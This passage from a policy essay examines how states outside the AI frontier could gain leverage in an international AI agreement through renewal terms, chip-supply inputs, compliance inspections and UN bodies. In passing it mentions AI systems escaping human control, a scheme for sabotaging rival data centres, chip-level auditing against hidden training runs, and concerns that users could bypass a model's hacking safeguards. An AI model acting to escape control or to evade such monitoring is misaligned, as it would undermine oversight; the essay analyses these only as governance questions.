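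Latecomers might also threaten the leaders' equipment. Hatz's review covers a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals' ability to sabotage each other's data centres deters them from racing for superintelligence. The proposal was meant for great powers, but a weaker state could make the same threat without being good at building AI. It would need good hackers or missiles and a willingness to face retaliation from a stronger enemy, which rules out nearly every weaker state. The review also includes a suggestion that threats to retaliate for such attacks would let AI powers coexist, so leaders could use deterrence too.

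States that supply chip parts or chipmaking machines have a safer form of leverage. Most of these schemes would put South Korea in the lower tier, along with the Netherlands, whose machines print the circuits on every advanced chip. Even without AI projects of their own, both could cause problems for the upper tier by refusing to sell, or by selling to customers the upper tier opposes. Both rely on American protection, so neither could do this lightly, but West Germany was in the same position when it held out for better terms on inspections. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 depends on whether it can buy foreign memory, so South Korea's memory makers could substantially affect how credible a Chinese threat to leave would be.

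## Reviewing and renewing an AI regime

Few excluded states could leave an AI agreement and catch up, or withhold something every chipmaker needs. The rest would have to rely on renewal dates and on meetings where they could object. NPT members used their one renewal date, in 1995, to get a test ban text and a resolution on the Middle East. An AI agreement would need much more frequent renewals, and the leading states might want less from everyone else by the time each one arrived.

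### How much changes between reviews

Reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years is tolerable because nuclear weapons technology changes slowly, but AI changes much faster. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the complexity of the tasks AI models can complete has been doubling every few months, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

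Researchers often measure AI capability by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. Published estimates of the doubling time run from about four months to about seven, so task length would double 15 times in five years at the faster rate and between eight and nine times at the slower one. If AI systems could do one-hour tasks when governments signed an agreement, five years later they could do tasks of about 33,000 hours at the faster rate, roughly 16 years of one person's full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do tasks of about 380 hours, or nine to ten weeks of full-time work.

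These figures illustrate how fast the clock runs and are not a forecast. Nobody knows whether either rate will last for five years, and an agreement that limited training would probably slow it. The same arithmetic gives these results for other intervals:

| Interval | Length | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's notice period for withdrawal | 4 months | 1 | 0.6 |
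| Gap between the UN's yearly AI dialogues | 1 year | 3 | 1.7 |
| Finke's optional extension | 2 years | 6 | 3.4 |
| NPT review cycle, and Finke's first term | 5 years | 15 | 8.6 |
| First term of the NPT | 25 years | 75 | 43 |

A fixed limit on training compute would also weaken between reviews. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run at Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could after five years match one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Unless the agreement also restricted research, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. If changes needed consensus, any government content to let the limit weaken could block them.

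More frequent meetings would help only if members could make decisions at them. Wasil and colleagues note that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus, and that critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention discuss new science at review conferences, but the convention has no inspectors, and members learned of a secret Soviet programme only from defectors.

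The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a better method. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds everyone without further ratification. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, the two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrial ones. An AI agreement with this rule could adjust its limit every year, and the lower tier's votes would count each time. But the United States and China would have to accept that others could outvote them on a matter of national security, which is a much bigger concession than phasing out refrigerants faster.

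### Finke's five-year term

Finke assumes that nobody can yet specify when it would be safe to raise the limit. His proposed agreement would impose the limit immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would then need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

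Finke adapts this from the ozone treaties. Governments weren't sure enough in 1985 to commit to cuts, so the Vienna Convention committed them to research, and the Montreal Protocol set limits two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so he would impose the limit first and leave the conditions for later. He gives the final decision to the parties because some governments worry about AI more than others, and an organization acting alone might write conditions that some of them found too lax or too strict.

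The conditions would have to deal with AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. Finke considers several ways to test whether a condition has been met, and all of them have weaknesses. A council of experts could certify that the danger had fallen, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. All these tests measure danger, so a government with a different complaint, such as that the leading states had kept the benefits to themselves, could not use the conditions to support it.

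The two-year extension is also weaker than it looks, because it needs the agreement of parties that have just failed to agree. In practice, the limit would lapse unless they reached some agreement.

### Who gains when a term runs out

If a limit lapses unless the parties renew it, a state that refuses weak conditions can end up with less protection than those conditions offered. Suppose the organization proposed conditions that the United States accepted and Norway found too lax. If Norway refused and the parties agreed on no extension, the limit would disappear and American companies could train models of any size. If the limit instead stayed in force until the parties agreed to relax it, Norway's refusal would keep the limit where it was, and Washington would have to offer Norway something to change it.

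The NPT worked differently, because its end would have released the states without nuclear weapons from their promise. The effect of a lapse rule therefore depends on whom the agreement restrains:

| Type of agreement | It lapses unless renewed | It continues unless changed |
|---|---|---|
| A few states develop frontier AI and the rest abstain | The rest gain leverage, if the leaders fear what they would build | The leaders gain, since they never have to offer anything by a given date |
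| Everyone accepts the same limit | The leaders gain, since they hold the most chips when the limit ends | The rest gain, if the leaders need their agreement to raise the limit |

The leading states would gain less from letting the regime lapse if they were close rivals. If the United States leads China by only about seven months, it might prefer another five years of restraint to a race it could lose. The states behind them would benefit from this fear of losing but could not control it.

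Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to end would use its last years to prepare for larger training runs, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal. States without large AI companies could do little of either. Renewals can also come very late, as when the United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The treaty allowed an extension of no more than five years.

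An agreement can have different renewal rules for different parts. Under a scheme like Scher and colleagues', the limit on training could continue until the parties agreed to change it, while the special position of the United States and China on the Executive Council ended after five years unless the other members renewed it. The other members could then end those privileges without losing the limit that protects them. Neither country would like this, but they would be giving up less than if the limit itself were put to a vote.

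### What other states could withhold at renewal

A government gains leverage from its consent only if the rules require it. If all 33 signatories in Finke's scenario (NATO's members and China) had to agree to renewal, the smallest would have as strong a veto as the largest. Turkey used such a veto in NATO to hold up Sweden's membership for about twenty months. Three days after Turkey approved it in January 2024, the American government cleared a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey that it had long delayed. Finke suggests a variation in which only a chosen group of signatories would have to agree. That would make renewal easier, but the United States and China would surely insist on being in the group, and most others would lose their veto.

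Besides consent, states have goods that the leaders want, but most of these goods would lose value during a five-year term. Data would lose value fastest. Companies have already collected most of the public internet, so a state can withhold only data that isn't online, such as hospital records, and few governments have those in a usable form. Minerals other than those China dominates are hard to use as a threat. Chile and Peru mine about a third of the world's copper, which data centres need in large amounts, but a buyer refused by one country can buy from another.

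Chip-making inputs should remain useful as leverage the longest, because only a few companies can supply them and those companies also provide continuing service. The Dutch company ASML's chip-printing machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so refusing to provide these would affect existing factories. A supplier can use such a threat only sparingly, because each use gives the customer another reason to pay for a substitute.

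The leading states would also need access for inspectors for as long as they feared hidden training runs. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors learn nothing else about what it is doing. The method works only if the data centre's operator cooperates. A state that withdrew cooperation at renewal would invite the same suspicion as Iran has by withdrawing cooperation from IAEA inspectors. Under Belfield's scheme it would also lose its supply of new chips, which would hurt a state with a small stock almost at once.

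The states with the most to withhold would probably be the least willing to withhold it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American allies. Germany and Italy fought hardest for a limited term in 1967, but by 1995 they supported the United States in making the treaty permanent. The developing countries would have more to complain about but could offer little except their votes. The two groups would be much stronger together, but when Poland and the European Commission objected to the American chip tiers in 2025, they said little on behalf of countries outside Europe.

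### Benefits that a supplier can take back

Governments have made it fairly clear that they would want stronger AI capacity in return, meaning the computers, skills and institutions to develop and use AI. Organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first dialogue on AI. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

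Arms control agreements have long offered benefits of this kind. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban helps its members with peaceful chemistry. Belfield would have an AI agency likewise share benefits and check compliance, with access to advanced chips as the main inducement. He concedes that his schemes would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers manage without huge numbers of chips.

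Promised access can end quickly. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers.

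The government evidently feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor flaws that were already known. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions by private letter and lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic promised to address security risks. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Fable 5 became available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted set of American organizations.

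The practical harm was small, since customers lost a model they had been able to use for three days and could still use the company's older ones. But the reports describe talks only between one government and one company, without the other countries affected. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion investment in chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. The episode also suggests that foreign markets provide weaker leverage, because Washington was ready to cut off all foreign customers from a company's best products when it thought security was at stake.

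Benefits differ in how easily the supplier can take them back and in how long they stay useful:

| Benefit | Can the supplier take it back? | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, within hours | As long as the supplier keeps it current |
| A share of each year's new chips | Yes, by stopping deliveries | As long as deliveries continue |
| Chips already delivered | No, unless they need a licence to run | A few years |
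| Downloaded model weights | No | Years for ordinary work, months at the frontier |
| Trained engineers | No, though employers abroad may hire them | A career |

A single grant of chips at signing would shrink to a negligible share of the world's total within a five-year term, as would a departing state's stockpile. A yearly share of new chips would keep its value, but the suppliers could stop it at any time. Training people avoids both problems better than anything else on the list. The Dialogue's co-chairs similarly wrote in their summary that "capacity, not access alone" should be built, as UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records.

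Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large reactor, for members whose suppliers cut them off for reasons unrelated to safeguards. An AI agency could similarly run data centres in a neutral country for members that lose access to computing power, but it would have to replace the chips every few years, whereas uranium stays usable in storage. Paying for the data centres would also be a problem. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. Even if the fund were fully raised and spent only on chips, it would buy fewer than 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, which is fewer than a single large training run like Grok 4's would need.

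### Shares and votes from the start

A state that distrusts promises could ask for part ownership or voting rights when it signs. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat, the organization that ran the first worldwide satellite telephone network, as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. The United States led Intelsat from 1964 through a company called Comsat, which began with about 61% of the shares and votes. The first agreement was explicitly temporary, and the permanent one, which governments signed in 1971, capped each member at 40% of the votes.

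Intelsat's other members did well at that renewal because the Americans needed them. An international call by satellite needed a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled their own telephone networks. But an AI model trained in Texas works without cooperation from anyone abroad. The leading states would give up control only if they badly wanted something else from the others, such as help in stopping secret projects.

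The developing countries had that kind of leverage over the Montreal Protocol. China and India stayed out at first, and their growing production of ozone-destroying chemicals could have cancelled the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to pay for developing countries to switch to safer chemicals, through a fund whose committee has seven members from each side. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. They got an equal say over the money before they joined, which made it much harder for the donors to take back.

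Finke cautions that a global AI project would need coordination that may be unprecedented and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single member. Smaller states may welcome that power, but it would worry them unless they had real votes in the project. If the agreement could end only once a particular state had joined the project, that state could keep the limit in force by staying out.

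A state can lose the use of its shares and votes. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, though nobody disputed who owned them. A state that held shares in an American AI company would face the same risk in a serious quarrel with the United States. Voting rights depend on the institution, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after it used chemical weapons. A suspension requires other members to act together, whereas one government could order the cut-off of June 2026 in an afternoon.

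Some lower-tier states already own stakes in the leading companies. State funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and one from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI. These stakes give them a share of any profits, but the June order covered all foreign nationals, including those from states that had invested.

### Companies hold most of the benefits

Governments would sign the agreement, but companies own the models, most of the chips and the income from both. The June order shows that the American government can stop a company from serving foreigners, but the government has not shown that it could make a company serve them on terms the company disliked. Congress could tax AI profits to pay for an international fund, or require companies to license their models abroad, but the companies would lobby against such a law and a later Congress could repeal it. The NPT had a similar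 weakness, since governments promised nuclear cooperation that their companies would mostly carry out. But many of those governments owned or closely controlled their nuclear industries, which isn't true of American AI.

Companies and governments have offered deals of their own. In May 2025 OpenAI proposed to help other countries build data centres in return for investment in its expansion elsewhere. Two months later Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, models and software. These offers would bring poorer countries capacity faster than any treaty could.

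McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's approach has the same drawback as such deals. The UN's scientific panel warned in July 2026 that a few companies and countries control AI, but it also recommended spreading AI quickly. The UN would rely on private investment to do this, which McNeil thinks would tie poorer countries more closely to the companies that already dominate. His argument has some support from the panel's preliminary finding that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026).

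Still, refusing the companies' help would leave those countries with less AI and hardly more independence. The terms matter more than who provides the money. If the foreign partner left, a country could keep running a data centre it owned, with staff it had trained and models it had downloaded, whereas a country that only rented access would lose it when the contract ended.

### The United Nations dialogue and panel

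States without frontier AI can take complaints to two bodies that the UN General Assembly created without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. Neither may cover military AI, so the promise Trump and Xi made in November about human control of military decisions is outside their remit.

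The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Developing countries took part as equals, which they cannot do in talks between Washington and Beijing or in the companies' own decisions. But the United States and China needed nothing that the meeting could give or refuse, and Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found their delegations strikingly reluctant to make collective commitments.

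An NPT review conference compares what governments have done with what they promised. The Dialogue has no promises to compare, and it can't inspect a data centre or change a limit on training. Its one procedural advantage is that two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write the summary themselves, so no government can strike out a paragraph as the nuclear-weapon states did in May 2026. But the summary commits nobody to anything. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the 18-page summary published in September recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

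The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will go to a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. When governments have to agree on a text, each can hold out for weaker wording. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder.

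The scientific panel may be more useful to the lower tier. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Yearly reports from the AI panel could give governments an agreed record to quote at a review, much as SIPRI's warhead counts do for NPT members.

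The panel's mandate limits it to assessing existing research, so it can't demand to test a model that a company has not released. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's independence from governments also protects it from the United States and China, but it leaves developing countries unable to direct the panel towards the subjects that concern them most.

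The panel has also described how hard it is to time any review. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports its warning that by the time scientists have enough evidence to understand advanced AI fully, it may be too late for effective safeguards. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027.

The General Assembly may decide at the review that September whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms. The resolution has no clause ending them if the Assembly does nothing, so they would presumably continue. Any government that wanted to end them would then have to propose it openly.
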